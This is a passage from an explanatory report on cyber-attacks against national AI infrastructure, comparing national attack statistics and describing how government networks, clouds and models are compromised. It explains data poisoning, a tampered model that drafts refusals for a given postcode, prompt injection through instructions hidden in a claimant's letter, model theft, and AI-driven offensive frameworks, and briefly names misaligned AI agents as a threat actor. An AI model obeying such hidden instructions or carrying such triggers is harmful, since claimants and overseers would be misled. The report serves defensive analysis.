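# Cyber-attacks on national AI infrastructure: what the attack counts measure, how AI systems are compromised, and what public agencies can do

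## National AI infrastructure and the ways it can be attacked

National AI infrastructure is the data centres, networks, datasets, models and services that a country's public bodies and essential services use to run artificial intelligence (AI). These have many different owners, and the term has no settled legal meaning. The US list of critical infrastructure sectors, for example, includes energy and water but not AI. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, urges the President to add AI to the list.

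Governments are already deploying AI, although the legal question remains unsettled. In May 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers everyday-language questions about tax, driving or benefits using about 80,000 pages of official guidance. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026), the service's own announcement, reports that more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pensions and most of its working-age benefits, is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The department says a member of staff takes every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In the United States, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg made Palantir's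 Maven Smart System a programme of record, a step towards building it into the military's command systems, according to ARI.

GOV.UK Chat is generative AI, which writes text, while the Universal Credit model is predictive AI, which scores or sorts cases. Both need much the same infrastructure.

### The layers and their owners

The bottom layer of national AI infrastructure consists of electricity, network cables and the data centres they feed, which are buildings full of specialised chips that run AI computations. Utilities own the supply. A cloud company, or a landlord who lets space to one, usually owns the building, and the public agency rents time on the machines.

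Cloud control systems are the layer above the machines. Administrators use this software to start computers, open storage and grant permissions. The cloud company owns the software, but the agency runs its own account within it. An agency administrator who leaves a storage area open to the internet can expose records even if the platform is otherwise secure. The next layer is the data stores, which hold case files, letters, guidance and logs. The agency collected these records and is responsible for them, even if they are stored on a company's disks.

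The machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data through training, testing and storing a model to running it. It produces a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds that file can run and alter the model. A government department can carry out all these steps itself for a modest predictive model. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) developed one that flags child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down. The department estimates that the model keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. But an AI company normally trains large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, long before any agency is involved.

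The top layer consists of the service that takes a query, passes it to the model and returns the answer, and the AI agents built on that service. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as searching, sending messages or changing records. The agency or its contractor generally builds this layer. The DWP sought a supplier for a telephone system that works out what a benefits caller wants and routes the call. TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* describes a contract of up to £23.4 million, under which the supplier must host the system in the UK on a dedicated cloud. The UK government has also engaged Anthropic, the US company behind the model Claude, to build a GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers. According to City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services*, Anthropic's engineers will pass on skills so that civil servants can maintain the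 tool in house. The civil servants can maintain the service and whatever they build on it, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights.

In generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency can therefore inspect only some of what it depends on. It also shares its dependencies with others. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, include everything from labelled data to hardware and update channels in the AI supply chain, and warn that a compromise there can affect organisations that are otherwise unconnected. This is an inference from how the market is structured, but it is hard to dispute because a handful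 of companies supply most of the large models.

### One letter through a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI assistant to read claimants' letters, retrieve case files and draft decisions. The office rents cloud machines and uses a language model that an AI company trained. The office's staff then trained the model further on several thousand past decisions. A caseworker approves or rejects every draft.

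A claimant writes that her employer has cut her hours from thirty a week to eighteen, and asks the office to review her payments. The post room scans the letter, and software converts the image to text and saves it in the data store. The assistant, an AI agent, finds her reference number in the text and searches the case store for her file, which contains last year's award, two payslips and a doctor's note. This step is called retrieval, which means fetching documents from a store and giving them to a model so that it can base its answer on them.

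The service combines the office's standing instructions, the letter and the retrieved papers into one long input and sends it to a data centre, where the model writes a draft stating that the payslips support the claim and that the payment should rise from next month. The agent uses another tool to file the draft in the case system and put it in a caseworker's queue. The caseworker reads it, perhaps closely or perhaps in a hurry, and approves it.

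If the office trains its next model on approved decisions, today's letter becomes part of next year's training data. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) singles out this loop as a security concern, because hostile material that enters through the live service can re-enter through the training set.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

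Security specialists classify the harm an attack does as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that nobody sees sensitive information without permission. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that they work when people need them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these definitions to AI. Confidentiality then covers the model's weights, its training data, what users type and what the model answers. Integrity requires that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the machines that train and run the model.

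The benefits office loses confidentiality if an outsider copies the case store, including the doctors' notes. It loses integrity if someone alters the model so that it drafts a refusal whenever a letter comes from a certain postcode. The drafts still read well, and a busy caseworker approves them. It loses availability if criminals encrypt the case system and letters pile up unread while claimants' rent falls due.

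Banerjee and Aarne, who write about the companies that build the most advanced models, think integrity gets far too little attention. They think market incentives already take care of availability, since an outage costs a provider revenue. That argument fits a public agency less well, because claimants cannot switch to another provider.

Protecting one of these properties can mean giving up another. On the night of 26 November 2026, the DWP detected what it later described as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department took a range of services offline as a precaution and found no evidence that personal details had leaked. The department gave up availability to protect the other two properties. Pensions and benefits were still paid as normal, but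 a news aggregator's page, Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, dates the return of the Universal Credit website to 2 December, six days after the attack, when online pension services were still down.

### Where attacks on machine learning strike

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker must control to achieve it. The attacker's goal may be to compromise availability, integrity or privacy (their word for confidentiality). For generative AI they add misuse, which means getting a model to do what its owner has tried to prevent.

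Four attacks matter most to an office like the one above. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training samples in the data stores and at the start of the pipeline so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Supply-chain compromise affects later stages of the pipeline and the model files, through an outside dataset, model or software package that the office or its supplier accepts without checking. In model theft, a thief either breaks in and copies the weights from the model files or reconstructs the model from the answering service's replies to queries, a method Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. Prompt injection targets the service and its agents through instructions in a letter or stored document, which the model then follows as if the office had given them.

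Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platforms beneath a model to traditional cybersecurity, so their taxonomy doesn't cover power, buildings or cloud accounts. Yet an intruder who takes over the right administrator's account may reach the case files, the pipeline and any weights the office stores without knowing anything about machine learning. Batzolis and colleagues object that NIST treats everything before deployment as a single training phase, although the people who could corrupt the work change from step to step. Their own model has 32 stages. The criticism is only partly fair, since Vassilev and colleagues do separate the first training on bulk text from later training on smaller, chosen sets. That distinction matters to the benefits office because different people could corrupt the AI company's scraped web data and the office's several thousand past decisions,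 and the office can check only the decisions.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and ordinary attacks

"AI cyber-attack" can mean three things. An attack on an AI system exploits how a model learns or processes input, through methods such as poisoned data and hidden instructions. An attack carried out with AI uses a model as a tool, for example to search for weaknesses or write deceptive emails, and the target may contain no AI. The term can also cover an ordinary attack, such as the use of a stolen password, on an organisation that runs AI. In that case, the AI fails or leaks data along with the organisation's other systems.

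The attacker who hit the DWP in November probably used AI, but the public evidence does not show an attack on the department's own AI systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that his office was more guarded the same day, and said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. The government did not name a suspect, describe the method or identify the agency behind the assessment. The department does use machine learning, but Martin reports no attack on its models.

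Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems need different defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of attackers who connect AI models to conventional hacking tools. According to the summary of its findings in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, these attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agency facing such attacks needs to fix known flaws sooner, and checking its training data will not help. Nor will keeping a server fully updated stop it from running a poisoned model. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, makes a similar distinction, treating securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI in defence as separate areas of work.

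A single operation can still combine them. Thapa and colleagues imagine an attacker using AI to help tamper with documents that an electricity company's AI assistant retrieves. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it.

### Who attacks, and for what

States want intelligence, and some want the means to disrupt a rival's services in a crisis. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the benefits office's systems could learn the addresses, illnesses and debts of millions of people, some of whom work in government. States also have reason to want advanced models, but they would try to steal those from the AI company.

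Criminals want money, and they can demand a ransom for the case system, sell identities or get false claims paid. Knowing how the model works would help them with false claims. The DWP keeps some of its Universal Credit model's criteria confidential, and a fraudster who worked them out would know what kind of claim escapes review. Activists want attention, so they would gain more from an assistant that insults claimants in public than from a quiet theft. Insiders have the most varied motives, including bribes, grievances and pressure from someone outside. They also need the fewest steps to attack, because the office has already given them access.

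Other lists of attackers differ slightly. Banerjee and Aarne include terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue ends their operators did not intend. Thapa and colleagues accept that naming actors helps an agency set priorities, but caution that AI changes what each kind of attacker can do. An agency that has dismissed activists as unskilled may therefore need to reassess the threat they pose.

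Batzolis and colleagues instead sort attackers by access, which brings in legitimate users, a group that lists of states and criminals tend to miss. Anyone with a claim can put text in front of the benefits office's model by mailing a letter. Such a person may want only a larger payment, and a system that watches for intruders will not detect them because they have not broken into anything.

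## What national cyber-attack counts measure

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 960,620,609 Chinese attempts to break into the island's critical infrastructure in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026). Taiwan's figure is about twelve million times Britain's, mainly because the two agencies count at different stages of an attack, from the first hostile signal to the eventual damage.

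### From a packet to an annual report

Suppose a computer abroad tries 500 common passwords on each of 20 staff accounts at the benefits office described earlier. Each guess travels as packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The office's login server refuses every guess and logs each refusal as one event, so the log gains 10,000 events.

An attack attempt is any hostile or suspicious event that a sensor has logged, such as a scan or a blocked login, whether or not it had any effect. Monitoring software flags events that look hostile and groups them, but this definition doesn't specify how to group them. If one machine makes 10,000 password guesses across 20 accounts, the software could record 10,000 attempts by counting each guess, 20 by counting each account, or one by counting the machine.

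People make the later decisions. Someone at the office has to notice the guesses, decide they are worth reporting and tell the national authority. Staff there decide whether the report describes an incident, meaning an event that harmed or endangered a system and needs a response, and they may grade its severity. Some incidents are breaches, in which someone gained access to data or systems without permission, and some breaches cause a loss that the victim can measure in money.

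An attack can reach a later one of these stages without being counted at an earlier one. If an attacker guesses a password correctly on the 7,312th try, the server logs what looks like a normal staff login, so the count of attempts may leave out the only one that succeeded. Victims also report incidents that no sensor detected. Instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, for example, are counted only if a caseworker notices and reports them.

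Even one monitoring system can support very different attack totals, depending on whether all suspicious emails are counted or only high-risk ones. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs checked 109,590,054 emails in 2025 and flagged 1,489,180 as suspicious, according to its annual review of government cybersecurity, *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026). It rated 1.77% of the suspicious emails, about 26,000, as high risk because an attachment exploited a known software flaw or behaved like advanced malware in an isolated test environment.

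### Taiwan's 2.63 million attempts a day

The National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million attempts a day, or about 30 a second, across nine sectors including energy, hospitals, finance and government offices. The daily average doubled from 1.23 million in 2023 to 2.46 million in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2026), then rose by 6% the next year.

Some news reports changed what the figures counted. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the 2.63 million attempts hit "one organization" every day. But the annual total of 960,620,609 divided by 365 is 2.63 million, so the figure must be the daily average for all of Taiwan's critical infrastructure. Paganini (2026), in *China-linked groups intensify attacks on Taiwan’s critical infrastructure, NSB warns*, wrote that "total incidents" had risen by 6%. The Bureau counted attempts and, as Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks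 against Taiwan in 2025* (2026) points out, did not say how many succeeded.

None of these accounts defines an attempt, which makes the Bureau's breakdown by tactic hard to interpret. The Bureau attributes 57% to the exploitation of hardware and software flaws, 21% to denial-of-service attacks, 18% to deceiving staff and 4% to attacks through suppliers. The Taipei Times applies these shares to "hacking operations", while Focus Taiwan applies the largest to intrusion attempts. If they are shares of attempts, Chinese hackers launched about 105,000 attacks a day through suppliers, which is hard to believe because getting into even one supplier's network takes preparation. The percentages may instead describe campaigns, or the Bureau may count every small step of an attack separately. Denial-of-service attacks are also hard to count, because they flood a service with requests from thousands of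 machines and a sensor could log each flood as one attempt or as millions.

A second Taiwanese count suggests how large the difference is. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' monthly bulletin, *資通安全網路月報* (2025), reports 89,438 security monitoring items from government agencies in August 2025. At its average rate for the year, the Bureau would have counted about 82 million attempts that month, over 900 times as many. The ministry's count covers only government agencies but includes attackers from anywhere, while the Bureau's covers nine sectors but includes only attempts it attributes to China. Government is one of those nine sectors, and the other eight seem unlikely to account for a gap of that size, so the Bureau is probably counting much smaller events.

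Agencies reported 158 incidents that same month. Successful attacks by testers in official exercises made up 53% of them, leaving 74 from other causes. Yet the ministry classed 36% of its monitoring items, or about 32,000, as "intrusion attacks", which it describes as mostly unauthorised access to systems. Presumably events get this label because they match a detection rule, not because a break-in has been confirmed. Over 2025, 85% of the incidents that agencies reported fell in the lowest of the ministry's four severity levels and none in the highest. Excluding incidents the ministry classed as "other", nearly 10% were equipment problems.

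Attacks are also hard to attribute because attackers usually route their traffic through other people's machines, so the address a sensor records is often only the last relay. Among the foreign relays in the ministry's 2025 monitoring data, 52% were in the United States, 11% in the Netherlands and 6% in Japan. An analyst therefore needs more than a source address to attribute an attempt to China. The press accounts do not explain how the Bureau made that attribution for 960 million attempts.

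### The United Arab Emirates and a change of unit

In October 2025, officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) put the number of attacks at about 150,000 a day. They gave a range of 90,000 to 200,000 a day in February 2026 and a figure of 800,000 a day in April. The October 2026 figure, "nearly 750,000", covered "recent months" rather than a single day, so it can't be compared directly with the April figure.

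If "recent months" means three months, the October 2026 figure comes to about 8,300 a day, a drop of 99% since April. Attackers are unlikely to have lost interest so abruptly. More plausibly, officials were counting something else, perhaps only attacks above a certain seriousness. The earlier figures do not establish a trend either. The October 2025 figure of 150,000 is within February's range, so the number of attacks may not have changed between those months. April's 800,000 is four times the top of that range, which could result from either a real surge or a wider network of sensors.

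The UAE also reported 128 confirmed incidents in the first 49 days of 2026. Setting that against February's daily range gives:

- at 90,000 a day, 49 × 90,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 34,000 attempts per incident
- at 200,000 a day, 49 × 200,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 77,000 attempts per incident

The ratio of one incident to every 34,000 to 77,000 attempts is not a success rate, because the 128 incidents are not a subset of the attempts. Some may have begun with a stolen password that no sensor flagged, or with an intrusion months before January. An authority can also confirm an incident in which nobody got in, such as a flood of traffic that took a website down. Neither number includes successful intrusions that went unnoticed.

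The ratio of attempts to incidents can also change while security stays the same. If the UAE doubled its sensors and each new one logged as many attempts as the old ones, the same 128 incidents would work out to one per 69,000 to 153,000 attempts, and the country would seem twice as safe. Attempts also aren't independent trials. Ten thousand password guesses from one machine against one well-protected account amount to a single test of the defences, so an agency that logs 50,000 attempts can't infer from the ratio that it should expect one incident.

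### Britain's fall from 204 to 80

The NCSC counts incidents much later in the process. From reports sent by victims and others, its staff select the incidents that need their support and grade them by severity. Incidents in the top three categories are nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) calls the highest category a national emergency, and the NCSC recorded none in the year to August 2025. The next category is highly significant incidents, which seriously affect central government, essential services, a large part of the population or the economy. Figures for the previous year come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*.

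| Year to August | Reports | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Nationally significant as a share of incidents handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

Between 2025 and 2026, the number of reports rose by 6%, but incidents handled fell by 21% and nationally significant incidents by 61%. There may have been fewer serious attacks, or the NCSC may have raised its threshold for the top categories or applied the old one more strictly. It may also have changed how it handles reports, for instance by counting several victims of one software flaw as a single incident. ITPro gives the 2026 totals but no reason for the fall, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers the launch of the review but doesn't mention the fall.

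The table shows that reports to the NCSC went up, so the fall did not begin with fewer people contacting it. 2025 looks like the exceptional year, since the nationally significant share in 2026 is close to that of 2024. Some of the rise that year was probably genuine. Highly significant incidents went from 12 to 18, and the head of the NCSC's parent agency cited attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover. But 109 of the 115 additional incidents were in the third category, the lowest that counts as nationally significant, where a slightly more generous reading of "significant" would have the most effect. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also overstated the result when he said that over half of the incidents handled were nationally significant, since 204 out of 429 is 48%.

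In November 2026 Horne presented the lower figures and warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. His forecast rests on how quickly AI can now find flaws in software, though Martin notes that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation of those flaws. The count covers the year that ended in August, so it is not evidence for or against his forecast.

The NCSC also publishes a sensor figure. Its Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of attack on their networks, matched and sent out more than 50 million events in 12 months, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK. That is about 137,000 a day, close to the figure the UAE gave in October 2025. If the British government led with this figure, Britain would appear to be attacked about as often as the UAE. Enrolment in the service also rose by 52%, and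 more subscribers mean more matches even if attackers are no more active than the year before.

Another British count is based on who was attacked. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), an account of a lecture Horne gave at the defence think tank, reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that state actors were behind about 75% of them. The total is higher than the 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August because it can include minor incidents at organisations such as power companies and hospital suppliers.

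Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported the same 200 attacks as the total for January to May, which would make the annual rate 480. The article also attributed all 200 to hostile states, whereas the NCSC's estimate implies about 150.

New Zealand's agency, also called the NCSC, uses the word "incident" more loosely than Britain's. Its *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* (2026) records 1,164 incident reports in three months, 77 of which received specialist technical support because of their potential national significance. The British NCSC would call the 1,164 "reports" and count only something like the 77 as incidents handled. If New Zealand's reports were scaled up to a year and compared with Britain's incidents handled, New Zealand would wrongly appear to suffer more than ten times as many incidents as Britain, which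 has about thirteen times the population.

### A billion scans a day in Utah

Officials in the US state of Utah count over a billion scans a day, about 380 times the daily count from Taiwan's National Security Bureau in 2025. Utah is very unlikely to face 380 times the threat from foreign intelligence services that Taiwan does.

A scan is a probe that checks whether a machine at a given address responds on a given port, a numbered channel that a service such as email or remote login listens on. Programs scan the whole internet automatically. A program that tests 1,000 ports at each address in a network of 65,536 addresses, a common size, sends about 65.5 million probes. If the firewall counts every probe, sixteen such programs could add more than a billion to the count in a day without anyone having chosen the network as a target.

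The Utah figure looks even odder beside a global estimate. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the security company Fortinet found more than 30,000 scans a second worldwide in 2024, or about 2.6 billion a day. Utah's figure is nearly two-fifths of that total, probably because Fortinet and Utah count scans differently or because Fortinet's sensors cover only part of the world's traffic.

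The figures so far, converted to daily averages, span almost ten orders of magnitude:

| Published figure | What the agency counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Scans | Over 1,000,000,000 |
| Taiwan, critical infrastructure, 2025 | Attempts attributed to China | 2,630,000 |
| UAE, February 2026 | Attacks, undefined | 90,000 to 200,000 |
| UK Early Warning service | Events sent to subscribers | About 137,000 |
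| Taiwan, government agencies, August 2025 | Monitoring items | 2,900 |
| New Zealand, first quarter of 2026 | Incident reports | 13 |
| UK, year to August 2026 | Reports | 5 |
| UAE, first 49 days of 2026 | Confirmed incidents | 2.6 |
| UK, year to August 2026 | Incidents handled | 0.9 |
| UK, year to August 2026 | Nationally significant incidents | 0.2 |

### Complaints and surveys

The Internet Crime Complaint Center, run by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), collects complaints from the public rather than data from sensors. Its annual totals combine computer intrusions with investment scams, romance fraud and other crimes that don't involve breaking into a computer. The totals rise when more victims learn where to complain, and they leave out victims who are too embarrassed to report a crime or haven't noticed it. But unlike firewall logs, the complaints record how much money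 victims lost.

Financial losses can change at a very different rate from incident counts. New Zealand's NCSC recorded 1,129 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the first, while direct financial losses fell by 52% to NZ$2.7 million. Its *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026* (2026) attributes 91% of those losses to 49 incidents. A few large thefts can therefore largely determine a quarter's losses while barely changing its incident count.

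Surveys can capture attacks that were never officially reported. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26 asks a sample of businesses and charities whether they noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. It measures the share of organisations affected, so a firm that received one fraudulent email counts the same as a firm that received ten thousand, and there is no need to decide how to group events. However, respondents can only report what they noticed, and firms with good monitoring notice more. The survey also doesn't sample government departments, so its results can't be used to estimate how often public agencies are attacked.

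A survey can measure breaches involving AI directly, which none of the national totals above does. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which 13% of organisations reported a breach involving AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper controls on access to their AI. IBM recruits organisations that have already had a breach, so 13% is too high an estimate for organisations in general. The figure is still more relevant to an agency planning an AI service than a count of scans is.

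### Incentives, and the case for counting

Agencies that count attacks have a motive to report high totals, because they also ask for money to stop attacks. The British review that warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents also described a new £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of an automated national defence system. A large total of blocked attacks also makes the defenders look effective, because every scan that a firewall drops counts as a repelled attack. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has a diplomatic motive too, since it wants other governments to treat Chinese hacking as a shared problem. It says it held talks and technical conferences on information security with more than 30 countries in 2025.

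Security companies benefit from the same numbers. After Horne's lecture, an executive at the security company OPSWAT spoke of the vast "daily scale of hostile activity" against Britain and said that most businesses had not realised how great the danger was until the NCSC released its figures. He then recommended scanning files in transit, a service OPSWAT sells. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, which quotes him, reports just over 200 incidents in a year, or about four a week.

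An agency can have an incentive to inflate its counts without doing so. The NCSC published a 61% fall in its most prominent number when it could have led with the 50 million events, and Horne told his audience in 2025 that far more attacks fail than succeed. There is also a good argument for publishing even crude sensor counts. If an agency keeps the same sensors and rules, errors in the level of the count largely cancel out when it compares months or sectors.

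Taiwan's figures are most useful when broken down by sector and by month. Total attempts grew by only 6% in 2025, but attempts against the energy sector rose about tenfold and those against hospitals and emergency services rose by 54%, while attempts against water and finance fell by about half. An electricity company's security manager can act on the energy figure. The count also peaked in May, around the first anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, and climbed again in November when Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim visited Europe. Sensor networks seldom change much within a few weeks, so a short peak is better evidence of a change in attackers' behaviour than an annual rise is.

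Both patterns still need to be interpreted with care. If energy companies installed new monitoring equipment that year, that could also have produced the tenfold rise in the sector's count. The Bureau compares its peaks with ceremonies, government statements, official trips abroad and Chinese military patrols. With so many kinds of event, almost any peak will fall close to one. The Bureau claims only "a certain extent of correlation" with the patrols, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

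Agencies could remove much of this doubt by publishing, with each total, the rule for what counts as one attempt and the number of organisations or sensors behind it. For example, enrolment in Britain's Early Warning service grew by 52%. If the number of events also grew by 52%, the average subscriber received as many alerts as before, and the increase in the total would reflect only the growth of the service.

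## How attackers reach government networks, clouds and data centres

An intruder can damage a public agency's AI system without attacking the model, because the case files, the model files and the cloud account are usually reachable from the same network as the agency's email. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote service, according to NCSC findings reported by ITPro.

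### The four routes

A public-facing application is a program that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a web form where claimants report a change in their working hours. A flaw in it may let an attacker read the database behind the form or take control of the server. The supplier normally issues a patch once it learns of the flaw, but some organisations are slow to install it. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that already had a patch, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary of the NCSC's annual review.

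An agency that installs AI software gives attackers more programs to target. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes an attacker tracked as JADEPUFFER that broke in through an AI workflow platform and went on to database extortion.

In phishing, the attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing and the theft of login details were together the most common type of incident in New Zealand in early 2026, according to the country's NCSC (*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, 2026).

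Misuse of a valid account means logging in with a real user's login details. The attacker may have phished them, bought them from another criminal or found them in a leak from an unrelated website where the user had the same password.

Attackers can get in through the remote services that staff and contractors use to connect from outside the building. Hackers who work with Integrity Tech, a Chinese company that US agencies link to the Chinese government, favour devices at the edge of a network because victims seldom monitor them closely, according to Executive Gov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026). Less skilled attackers also use remote access. Pro-Russian activists have reached industrial control screens with default or weak passwords, and Executive Gov reports that some of these activists changed settings and caused downtime.

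The 88% figure is a good reason to defend all four routes, but an agency can't use it to decide which to defend first, because ITPro doesn't break it down by route and the routes overlap. If an attacker phishes a password and later logs in with it, an investigator could record either phishing or misuse of a valid account. The figure also describes large organisations, so it may fit a national department better than a small council.

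Staff can also move data out of the network themselves. The NCSC warns of "shadow AI", in which employees transfer sensitive data to personal devices to use AI tools their employer has not approved. For example, a benefits caseworker who wants a long letter summarised might copy it to a personal phone that the office doesn't monitor.

### From one password to the model

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office types her password into a fake login page. The attacker can now open whatever she can, which includes case files but not the AI model. To get further, the attacker needs an account with more authority, perhaps that of an administrator who has used the same computer. Security specialists call this gain in authority "privilege escalation" and the spread from one machine to the next "lateral movement".

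How far an intruder gets depends heavily on whether the security team notices. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test intrusions by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) at critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. At one organisation, the testers took over several workstations, gained privileges across the network and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. The other organisation's security team caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers then started again on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, and the team still intercepted part of their work. Two organisations are far too few to show which result is typical.

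An intruder who reaches the data store can copy or alter the case files. Alterations matter more once the office has an AI assistant. If the intruder changes one page of guidance on part-time earnings, the assistant may retrieve that page for thousands of claims and draft the same wrong decision each time.

An intruder who reaches the model files can copy the weights or replace them with an altered set. The office faces this risk only if it stores the model in its own account, rather than sending queries to a model that the AI company runs on its own machines.

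Attackers gain the most by breaking into the cloud control system, because with an administrator's account they can reach and delete both the data and any model files.

The assistant has its own account, which it uses to search files and save drafts. An intruder who takes over the assistant gets only the permissions the office gave it, so an assistant that can read one claimant's file at a time is much less useful to a thief than one that can read them all. ExecutiveBiz (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that measures meant to stop an intruder from spreading become ineffective because AI agents already hold the credentials they need.

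Attackers also steal access to AI models because running a large model costs money. ExecutiveBiz summarises a case from the security company Sysdig in which an attacker used language models to gain administrator access to an Amazon cloud environment in under eight minutes. The attacker moved across 19 identities and then ran AI models on the victim's account. Amazon has since reported a larger operation, which its decoy systems recorded in October and early November 2026. The attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). An agency that opens an account with an AI provider may therefore attract thieves who have no interest in its records.

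### What AI tools have changed

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use a language model to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. According to MeriTalk, it did not give a number or name the federal agencies. The alert is therefore good evidence that these attacks reach government networks, but not of how often they do.

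The FBI published a warning about one framework, ARTEX, on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in government, defence, energy, health care and other sectors. The FBI linked it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the original code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. The number of attackers could be higher or lower, since one person can run several panels and a careful attacker would hide them.

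The FBI said ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. If that is correct, the assumption that activists or petty criminals lack the skill to break into a government network is out of date.

The evidence on speed is harder to compare because the figures measure different intervals. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from the choice of target to privileged access in under three hours. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. CrowdStrike, another security company, puts the average "breakout time", the interval before an intruder spreads beyond the first machine, at 29 minutes. The accounts of the two companies' averages don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and both companies sell products that detect intruders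 quickly. But even an intruder who needs three hours could gain privileged access overnight, before anyone noticed at an agency without night-time security staff.

Reports also disagree on scale. CrowdStrike studied a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. ITPro reports that the group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, while The Vanguard USA reports that it breached about 140 targets, also in 11 days. If both are right and each target was a separate organisation, the group breached up to 70% of the organisations it attacked, which would be a remarkable success rate. However, a "target" may be a single system, and one organisation may have several.

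Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks the main change is that more targets now get an attacker's close attention. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents make it practical to examine even a minor agency's forgotten websites and custom software, so obscurity no longer protects it. Roth adds that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports. That decision would be particularly hard for a benefits office, because shutting down the case system to stop an intruder would also stop payments.

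For now these frameworks give up stealth for speed. An agent that tries hundreds of approaches in an hour can trigger many more sensors than a patient human would, so a country's count of attack attempts could rise several times over with no increase in the number of attackers.

### Old techniques at greater speed

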